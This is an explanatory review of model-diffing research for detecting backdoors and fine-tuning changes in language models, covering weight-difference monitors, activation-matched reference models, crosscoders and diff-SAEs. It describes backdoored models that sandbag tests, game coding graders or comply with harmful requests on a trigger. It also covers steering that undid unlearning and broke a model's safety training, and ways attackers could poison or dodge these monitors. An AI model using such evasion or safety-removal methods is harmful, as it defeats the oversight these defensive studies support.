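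$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component measures how far the input extends along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length one, and the $u_i$ are all at right angles to one another, as are the $v_i$. The component with the largest $\sigma_i$ accounts for more of the change than any other single component could.

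Here is an invented example with two activations:

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{post}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.7 & 0.2 \\ 1.4 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.4 \\ 1.1 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\Delta W = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

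For an input of length one along (0.8, 0.6), fine-tuning moves the output by 2 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), but for one along (−0.6, 0.8), it moves the output by only 0.5. Someone who could watch only one direction would choose (0.6, 0.8), even without knowing what it represents.

Zhong and Raghunathan describe a simple case in which a trained behaviour must leave a single direction. Suppose fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts a matrix to change its output on one fixed input $a$. Each gradient step adds a matrix $g_t a^\top$, where $g_t$ is the step's push on the output. Since $a$ is the same every time, the total is

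$$\Delta W = \Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)\, a^\top$$

which has only one component. Training a backdoor resembles this case, because the examples share a trigger and often a style of answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data is more varied, so its effects should spread over more directions.

### Setting the alarm without an example of the fault

In each layer, the method decomposes the two matrices that write the results of attention and of the feed-forward block into the model's main channel. It keeps the top 20 output directions $u_i$ from each. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

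The monitor first runs on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. It then flags any token whose similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's range. Suppose the range for (0.6, 0.8) in the example is −0.30 to 0.55. Activations of (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.32 and pass, while activations of (1, 2) have a similarity of 0.98 and are flagged.

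Nobody has to supply an example of the bad behaviour, because the directions come from the weights and the ranges come from ordinary use. There is also a limit on false alarms. Suppose $n-1$ normal conversations have set a range and another normal one arrives. Each of the $n$ is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one has a $1/n$ chance of exceeding the old maximum, and the same chance of falling below the old minimum. For $t$ directions, the chances add up to at most

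$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and the monitor skips the last three, which leaves 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%, or 10% if the monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, as in the experiments. The measured rates are around 1% or lower, presumably because an odd conversation tends to be odd along many directions at once.

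Each range depends on the most extreme values, so a single triggered prompt among the ordinary conversations could hide later uses of the backdoor. The published procedure also widens a range after every alarm, so its detection rates apply only to the first time a trigger appears. A company using it would need to keep flagged inputs out of the ranges until someone had examined them.

### Results on backdoors and unlearned topics

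Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Five had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. Another five came from a competition whose organisers had poisoned the human feedback used in training. The researchers made the rest themselves by fine-tuning all the weights.

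| Fine-tuning | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, five models | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Poisoned feedback, five models | 99–100% | 0.50–0.84% |
| All weights, earlier version of the paper | 100%, 75% and 44% | 0.76–1.20% |
| All weights, latest version | averages of 93–100% | below 1% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% is a median. The LoRA result is probably weak because of the triggers, which were "BadMagic", "2024" or "OpenAI". The last two were common in the ordinary chats, so the ranges already covered them.

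The improvement in the last row seems to come from new test models. The results for poisoned feedback are the same in both versions, which suggests that the detector did not change. The earlier version had one model for each kind of trigger, while the latest has three, each tested at five stages of training. Where either of two words could trigger the backdoor, the monitor flagged 71–85% of triggered completions after 100 training steps and all of them from 300 steps onwards. The average over those fifteen tests is 93%.

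A simpler way to use the base model is to run each prompt through both models and measure the distance between their activations. At a 2% false alarm rate, this caught 12–97% of triggered prompts on the poisoned-feedback models, while the weight directions caught 99–100%. The simple distance also flagged 39–85% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Safety training had also changed the model's response to harmful requests, and a single distance can't distinguish that change from the backdoor, but separate directions can. In one of these models, a direction from layer 4 almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This direction was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so keeping the ten largest per matrix would have missed it.

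The second set of tests used models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic. The monitor set its ranges on chats with that topic filtered out, then ran on questions about the topic.

| Model | What it was trained to forget or refuse | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36% | 0.74% |
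| Circuit Breaker | harmful requests | 95% | 0.90% |

The paper's 91% for unlearned content is the median of these three results, so it doesn't reflect the result for Zephyr-RMU, where the method missed almost two thirds of the questions.

### Steering away from the fine-tuning

When a token falls outside the range for $u_i$, the monitor can also ablate that direction by subtracting $(a \cdot u_i)\,u_i$ from the activations for the rest of the response. This should push the model back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning. For Zephyr-RMU, ablation recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge. The table gives percentage scores on two tests of hazardous knowledge, WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, and on the general exam MMLU.

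| State of the model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Steered, 0.94% false alarms | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| Steered, 8.54% false alarms | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

With the looser alarm, steering recovered 77% of the loss in biology and 39% of the loss in cybersecurity. The unlearning had evidently blocked access to much of the knowledge without deleting it.

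Steering also broke the Circuit Breaker model's safety training. Starting the model's answer for it with a compliant phrase did not work on its own, but combined with steering it produced harmful answers to 82% of requests, as judged by another language model. The subtraction works the same way whether fine-tuning added a fault or a safeguard.

Steering restored less knowledge in the WHP model. Its output then identified Aragog as a creature from Harry Potter, but named R. L. Stine as the author and placed the creature on an invented planet. This model had been trained on false facts about the books, and removing a few directions didn't restore the true ones.

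### Reading the directions afterwards

None of the monitoring or steering above needed labels. Zhong and Raghunathan then read the chats at the extremes of each direction to see what fine-tuning had taught the model. "Harry Potter" appeared in 94 of the extreme chats for the WHP model and in at most four for any of the five other models they compared. An auditor who didn't know about the unlearning could have guessed its subject from those chats.

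They also examined OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each chat version with its base model on a million conversations. GPT-5.1 read ten chats from each end of every direction and labelled them in at most ten words. Refusals came up in 1.6% of the labels for OLMo and 5.7% for each of the others. Mathematics was most common for Llama. More surprisingly, several directions for OLMo and Qwen involved writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and roughly 0.1% of a sample from it was about Midjourney.

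The researchers tested some of these leads on the models' behaviour. In one test, they gave the models 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate. When asked for a birthday message, Qwen wrote one and then repeated a wrapped-gift emoji over and over. The evidence for their claim that Qwen had learned Chinese political content is weaker. Six of Qwen's labels mentioned politics and none of the other two models' did, but the Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme chats, 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's.

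The labels were often poor. Around 40% contained a word beginning with "end" or "conclusion", partly because the researchers had cut each chat off at its most extreme token and GPT-5.1 described the cut. For one Llama direction, the label mentioned only truncated sentences, although two of the ten chats, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese politics. The others ranged from programming to Japanese menus. Such mixtures are unsurprising, because singular vectors must be at right angles to one another and a network's own features need not be. Learned dictionaries for comparing two models do not have this restriction.

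### Training a trusted model to imitate a suspect one

The simple distance between two models' activations failed because ordinary fine-tuning also moves them apart. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train those ordinary differences away first. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly ten thousand harmless prompts. The training minimises

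$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{l} \left\| h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \right\|^2$$

where $X$ is the set of harmless prompts and $h_l$ is a model's list of activations at layer $l$ on the prompt's last token. The suspect stays fixed, and the trained anchor becomes the reference. It learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, but has no examples from which to learn a hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The remaining mismatch on a new prompt is its anomaly score:

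$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\right)$$

They also tried the straight-line distance between the activations, which usually separated triggers less sharply.

To find out where a suspect model behaves oddly, the researchers score 518 groups of ten prompts and read the highest-scoring ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the relevant groups came first, and "shuffled" is the average for random orderings. The last two columns show standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

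| Suspect and hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Shuffled | Real triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, slants policy answers for federal officials | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, hostile reply to a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2, jailbreak by a memorised suffix | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
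| Gemma 2, deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3, games its coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor doesn't know the triggers in advance, so their very high scores are less useful than the high scores of related prompts. For the Voldemort model, general prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, though neither would set off the behaviour. For the model with the deployment marker, Haselhorst and colleagues found that phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, and an auditor could work towards the trigger from those.

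A memorised suffix has no related prompts. On the two models trained with one, the top groups were requests for help with things such as cyberattacks and explosives, which suggests that somebody had tampered with refusals but gives no hint of the suffix. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested both models, and the weight directions flagged every use of the suffix. A monitor that waits for the trigger works better here, but an audit could warn a developer before anyone has used it.

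Two of the results need more caution. OLMo 3's last training was almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so prompts about grading might have ranked first even if the model had never learned to cheat. For Qwen, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first by straight-line distance, and the same comparison between Llama 2's base and chat versions showed no such peak. This links the difference to Qwen's later training, but can't show that anyone intended censorship.

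The researchers also trained Voldemort models to stay close to the anchor's activations, as an attacker who knew about the method might. This made the backdoor unreliable, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But in one of their runs the backdoor still worked on 48% of its triggers, which an attacker might accept, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518. An auditor reading only the top 5% would have stopped at 26th and missed that group.

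### When the earlier model or the change is unsuitable

Both methods need an earlier model that does not share the fault. If the base model already contains a backdoor and fine-tuning does not change it, subtracting the weights cancels it. If the anchor contains the same backdoor, both models respond to the trigger in the same way and the mismatch disappears. A clean result therefore shows only that fine-tuning added nothing conspicuous.

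A defender sometimes has no base model to subtract. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this case on the five poisoned-feedback models by decomposing the fine-tuned weights alone. With false alarms at about 10%, they caught every attack on two models, but only 43–45% on two others and 7% on the last, which is worse than flagging inputs at random. An attacker can also spoil the subtraction by reordering the fine-tuned model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but means the two sets of weights no longer line up. The difference would be suspiciously large, so a defender could notice the tampering but not isolate what fine-tuning added.

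Activation matching is less strict, because the anchor need not be an ancestor of the suspect model. For the models with memorised suffixes, the anchor was the chat version of Llama 2, which shares only their base model. This makes the results ambiguous, because two separately trained chat models refuse different requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to tell such differences from tampering.

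The change must also stand out from everything else that fine-tuning did. After a short, narrow round of training, a backdoor is likely to be among the top 20 directions in at least one matrix. A company's full chat training changes far more, and the size of a direction is a poor guide to what was in the data. About 4% of the sampled fine-tuning examples for OLMo concerned politics, but none of the labels did. Translation made up 6% of the examples and had 37 labels. Some of the missing topics may be in directions below the top 20, and the labelling may have missed others. Nobody has tested activation matching on this problem at scale either, since all the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters.

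A fault can also be too common to stand out. If a model flattered users in most ordinary conversations, the reference would learn to reproduce the flattery and the mismatch would disappear. The weight monitor would also miss it, because its ranges would have been set from the same conversations. One of the largest directions in the weight difference might still correspond to the flattery, but an auditor would have to interpret those directions to find it.

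## Comparing a base model with its chat version through a shared dictionary

A dictionary of latents may separate the effects of fine-tuning more cleanly than singular vectors do. But training a separate SAE on each model would produce two dictionaries that divide up the activations differently, and researchers would have to work out which latents correspond. To avoid this matching, Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024, a single SAE trained on both models at once.

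Model diffing usually compares a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its chat version, which the developer has trained further to answer users and refuse some requests.

### One strength and two directions

The crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer for the same token, $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{chat}}$. From these it computes one strength $z_i$ for each latent:

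$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + w_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_i\big)$$

Each model has its own decoder, so each latent has two directions:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = c^{\text{base}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = c^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

If only the chat model has a feature, the latent for it needs a chat direction, but a base direction would not help to reconstruct anything. Training should therefore shrink the base direction towards zero. How readily this happens depends on the last term of the loss:

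$$\text{loss} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of the lengths, or norms, of its two directions. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes this sum as a key design choice because it encourages latents to belong to one model only. The alternative is to join the two models' activations into one list and train an ordinary SAE on it. Its penalty would use the length of the joined direction, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Leaving out $\lambda$, the two penalties for a latent with a strength of 1 compare as follows.

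| Base length | Chat length | SAE on joined activations | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

Cutting the base direction from 0.1 to zero lowers the crosscoder's penalty by 0.1, twenty times the reduction in the ordinary SAE. The pressure to shrink a short direction stays the same all the way down to zero, so a direction that helps the reconstruction only slightly tends to disappear completely. The crosscoder's penalty is also the same, 2, for one latent that serves both models as for two latents that serve one model each, whereas the ordinary SAE's penalty for the shared latent would be only 1.41.

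### Sorting latents by relative norm

After training, a researcher can compare the lengths of each latent's two directions. The relative decoder norm puts the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

Latents that score 0.1 or lower count as base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those that score 0.9 or higher as chat-only. Here are three invented examples.

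| Latent | Base length | Chat length | Relative norm | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.80 | 0.04 | ½ (1 − 0.76/0.80) = 0.025 | base-only |
| F | 0.90 | 1.00 | ½ (1 + 0.10/1.00) = 0.55 | shared |
| G | 0.06 | 1.20 | ½ (1 + 1.14/1.20) = 0.975 | chat-only |

A latent whose base direction is half as long as its chat direction scores 0.75 and belongs to no group. The cut-offs are conventions, and they don't carry over to papers that compute the score differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, divides the base length by the sum of the two lengths.

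This sorting uses no labels. The lengths are part of the trained dictionary, so a computer can sort tens of thousands of latents without anyone reading texts. But the relative norm ignores which way the directions point, so it counts a latent as shared if both models use it equally strongly, even if they write it along different directions.

When Anthropic compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of it, the relative norms formed three clear peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1. The crosscoder initially seemed to have found what fine-tuning added, removed and left unchanged.

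### Early signs of trouble

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the model-exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and that many responded to apparently unrelated contexts. To find out why, they built artificial activations for two imaginary models from features they had chosen. The exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones when there were 700 true features and only 1,024 latents in the dictionary, but not when there were 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

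Their proposed explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose that representing a feature lowers one model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds 2 to the penalty. An exclusive latent then has a net benefit of 1. A shared latent lowers both errors and adds both penalties, for a net benefit of 2. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive latent is learned only if it is useful on very many tokens, which often means it responds to several different things. Real dictionaries are far too small for everything a language model represents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by reserving some latents for shared features, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also partitions the dictionary in advance.

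The base and fine-tuned models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the readable ones in both groups were active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. This result was harder to explain because, taken literally, it would mean that fine-tuning removed about as many features as it added. The imaginary models reproduced the pattern only when the researchers gave both models the same features but made them active at different times. The crosscoder then represented features that were rarely active in both models at once as exclusive, in similar numbers for each model. So an exclusive latent could correspond to a feature that both models have.

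### Two ways to mistake a shared feature for a new one

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (NeurIPS 2025) that this happens in real models. They trained a crosscoder with the standard penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using activations from layer 13 of 26 on a mixture of web pages and chats. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and 3,176 were classified as chat-only by their relative norm. The loss function can make latents falsely appear chat-only in two ways.

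The first is complete shrinkage, which affects features that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Suppose that on some token a feature extends 1 along its direction in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, with a latent strength of 1 and $\lambda = 0.8$. A base direction of length 0.4 would reconstruct the base model's part of the feature exactly, but would add 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the penalty. Removing that direction leaves a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, so the loss is lower without it. The chat direction remains, because the loss on the chat side is lowest at a length of 0.6. The latent's relative norm is then 1, while the true proportions would give 0.8. The missing part of the feature ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

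The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because sharing a latent does not lower the penalty. Suppose a feature is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with a strength of 3 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a strength of 3 and one direction of length 1. Their combined penalty is also 3 + 3 = 6, and the reconstructions are identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent even though it is the accurate description.

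Training favors decoupling even more when the two models use the feature on overlapping but different sets of texts. An accurate dictionary would need one latent for the texts on which both models use it, one for the chat model's extra texts, and one for the base model's. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss and free the third to represent something else. A very similar situation produced equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's imaginary models. Minder and colleagues also found direct evidence of decoupling in their own crosscoder, where some chat-only latents pointed in exactly the same direction as a base-only latent.

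### Measuring a latent's presence in each model

A zero-length base direction shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use the latent to reconstruct the base model. Latent scaling tests whether the feature is nevertheless there. It takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple of it, $\beta$, that best fits each model's actual activations $x$ over many tokens:

$$\beta_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\|\beta\, z_{i,t}\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - x_t\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t z_{i,t}\,(x_t \cdot d_i^{\text{chat}})}{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_t z_{i,t}^2}$$

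The ratio $\nu_i = \beta_i^{\text{base}} / \beta_i^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both have it equally. The researchers use a ratio because $\beta_i^{\text{base}}$ alone would be hard to interpret. Directions overlap, so even a feature that is new to the chat model may line up slightly with something in the base model.

Here is an invented chat-only latent whose chat direction has length one and whose base direction has length zero, on three tokens.

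| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent's strength | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat activations along its direction | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Base activations along its direction | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

$$\beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{1.1 + 3.8 + 4.2}{1 + 4 + 4} = 1.01, \qquad \beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{0.9 + 3.4 + 3.6}{1 + 4 + 4} = 0.88, \qquad \nu = 0.87$$

The feature has a relative norm of 1, the highest possible score for belonging to the chat model, but it is nearly as strong in the base model.

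To tell which artefact is responsible, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on two parts of the activations. If shrinkage caused the mistake, the feature should be in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which gives a high error ratio. If decoupling caused it, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, which gives a high reconstruction ratio. They accept a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These cut-offs are again a choice, but the researchers also calculated both ratios for shared latents to see what high values look like.

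Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of the shared latents, and some error ratios were as high as about 0.5. The problem also appeared in a smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of its shared latents. Shrinkage was worse there than in the newer crosscoder, but some of its exclusive latents passed both tests, so the method had found some real differences as well as false ones.

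### A fixed quota in place of the penalty

The BatchTopK crosscoder removes the penalty that causes both problems. For every token in a training batch, it scores each latent by its strength times the sum of its two lengths. In a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the strengths with the $nk$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, a token has 100 active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

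The crosscoder can now keep a base direction that improves the reconstruction even a little, because the direction's length no longer adds to the loss. Twins also become wasteful, since they take up two places in the quota where one shared latent would take up one. Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the same data with the same average number of active latents, and the counts changed substantially.

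| Group | Relative norm | Standard crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The base-only group nearly vanished, as one would expect if much of it had consisted of twins. Some of the remaining imbalance arises because the chat model's activations are larger overall, which shifts the relative norms of all latents upwards.

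The remaining chat-only latents had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. The cut-off of 0.9 applies to two dictionaries whose norms have different distributions, so the counts do not show that chat training added exactly 134 features or that the other 3,042 were all false. When the researchers instead took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, more of them passed the scaling tests than in the standard crosscoder's chat-only group. By this better measure, the BatchTopK crosscoder found more real differences, although fewer of its latents met the 0.9 cut-off. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

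The quota also favors shared latents. A shared latent that lowers each model's error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces an exclusive latent that lowers one model's error by 1.0. To correct this, Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate quota. This produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

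### Adding chat latents to the base model

The scaling test shows where a feature is present, which doesn't yet mean that it affects what the model writes. To test that, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13 and added the contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$:

$$x' = x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

They then fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and compared this hybrid's next-token predictions with the real chat model's. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Using unaltered base activations gives the full gap between the hybrid and the chat model. A set of latents is important if adding it closes much of that gap.

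The test covered 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The gap was more than three times as large on the first few tokens of an answer as over whole answers, probably because those tokens often determine whether the model will comply or refuse. With both crosscoders, replacing the base version of every latent with its chat version closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over tokens two to ten (the researchers skipped the first token of each answer). The two designs therefore captured similar amounts of the difference in behaviour.

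The two crosscoders differed in whether relative norm could find the latents that mattered. Each group of 3,176 latents was ranked by relative norm and split in half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the KL divergence gap on early tokens, and the bottom half only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the two halves did about equally well over full answers, and the bottom half did better on early tokens. When the standard crosscoder's latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, its top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. This is strong evidence that latent scaling measures something real, because the ranking doesn't use KL divergence.

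The crosscoder's encoder uses the chat model's activations to compute $z_i$, so the experiment measures how much of a known difference some latents carry. It doesn't offer a way to give a base model chat behaviour without having the chat model. Much of the difference also lay outside the dictionary. Over full answers, replacing only the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the reconstructed part, but on the early tokens it closed much less.

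The difference between the two models is concentrated on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the chat model's. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on these markers. Using the real chat activations on the markers and base activations everywhere else did at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token. A safety team could use this to decide where to put a monitor without knowing what any of the latents represents.

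### Training an SAE on the difference

If the purpose is to find what changed, a dictionary that must also reconstruct everything that stayed the same may be wasteful. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compare the BatchTopK crosscoder with two simpler methods. One trains an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and uses latent scaling to pick out the latents that are weak or absent in the base model. The other subtracts first and trains an SAE on what is left:

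$$\delta = x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\delta} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

A feature that is identical in both models cancels out in $\delta$ and needs no latent. If a feature has magnitude 1.0 along a direction in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, 0.6 remains, so this diff-SAE can represent strengthened features as well as new ones. But each latent has only one direction, so the dictionary alone doesn't show whether a feature is new or strengthened. Crosscoders have a related weakness. Minder and colleagues say theirs can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old one that has started to appear in different contexts.

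Dumas and colleagues ran the same KL test on each method. Adding the diff-SAE's whole reconstruction to the base activations closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Adding the leftover error instead closed 30% for the diff-SAE and 60% for the crosscoder. The two figures for each method can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in activations, so covering half the distance can remove well over half the divergence.

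The diff-SAE kept its advantage when the researchers used only latents under a limit on the scaling ratio. It closed 40–60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat model's SAE closed about 10–20%. The diff-SAE had far more latents under the limit, which could have explained its advantage, so the researchers trained a smaller one with 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 37% of the gap with the strictest limit, 55% with a looser one and 82% with all its latents.

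The test somewhat favours the diff-SAE, which is trained to reconstruct $\delta$, the quantity that the test adds to the base activations. A perfect reconstruction would give the chat activations exactly. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary covers the change well, but not that its individual latents correspond to the separate things that chat training taught the model. Dumas and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default method and that diff-SAEs look particularly promising, but that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the right answer. They planned to test the methods on models with deliberate, known changes.

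*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a crosscoder with a diff-SAE on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with a planted backdoor, and also reports better results for the diff-SAE. But its crosscoder's penalty counts only how strongly latents activate, not the lengths of their directions. Anthropic's design includes those lengths, which encourages exclusive latents, so the result is weak evidence about standard crosscoders and even weaker evidence about BatchTopK crosscoders.

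In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained diff-SAEs at about the same time and used behaviour to choose which latents to examine. They looked for tokens on which the two models' predictions differed most, then estimated which latents would most reduce that difference if added to the base model. This can cut a large dictionary to a short list before anyone reads an example.

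### Where the researchers relied on reading

The relative norms, scaling ratios and KL results are all computed without interpreting the latents, but the investigation began with researchers reading them. Dumas and colleagues write that when they looked at the standard crosscoder's chat-only latents, most made no sense and seemed like noise, which led them to develop latent scaling.

Automatic labelling with Llama 3.3 70B later supported their suspicion. In the standard crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had clearly lower label scores than the others. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same regardless of how strongly a latent was affected.

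Readability was a useful clue here, but it is weak evidence that a latent is real, because SAEs trained on random networks can also get good label scores. It is even weaker evidence that a latent belongs to only one model. A decoupled latent could have an obvious meaning, such as refusing a request, and still be wrongly classed as chat-only because the base model has the same feature. Only measuring the latent in both models can show whether it is chat-only.

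The researchers could also have spotted the problem by counting the tokens on which each latent was active, without interpreting the latents. In the standard crosscoder, the error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a latent was active, so the most frequently active latents tended to be those affected by shrinkage. Anthropic had already reported that exclusive latents were unusually active.

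To find out what chat training had taught the model, Minder and colleagues had to read examples that activated the BatchTopK latents. They formed a guess about each latent and wrote new prompts to test it. One latent was active on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and others when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings. The researchers then strengthened two of these latents while the chat model processed a question about making cheese. Strengthening the harmful-request latent produced an answer that began with a refusal to give instructions, citing complexity and safety, while strengthening the stereotype latent produced a warning against stereotypes. Both answers still went on to discuss cheesemaking. The difference between the answers supports the names given to the two latents better than the activating examples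 could alone.

Even carefully chosen names can be wrong. A summary table in the paper describes latent 20384 as responding to requests for harmful instructions, but the paper shows elsewhere that the latent has a strength of zero on "How to build a bomb?" and 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people. It is the stereotype latent, and the table seems to have the wrong description. The error would not affect a monitor that used the latent's measured behaviour, but a developer who chose the latent from the table to catch bomb-making requests would miss them.

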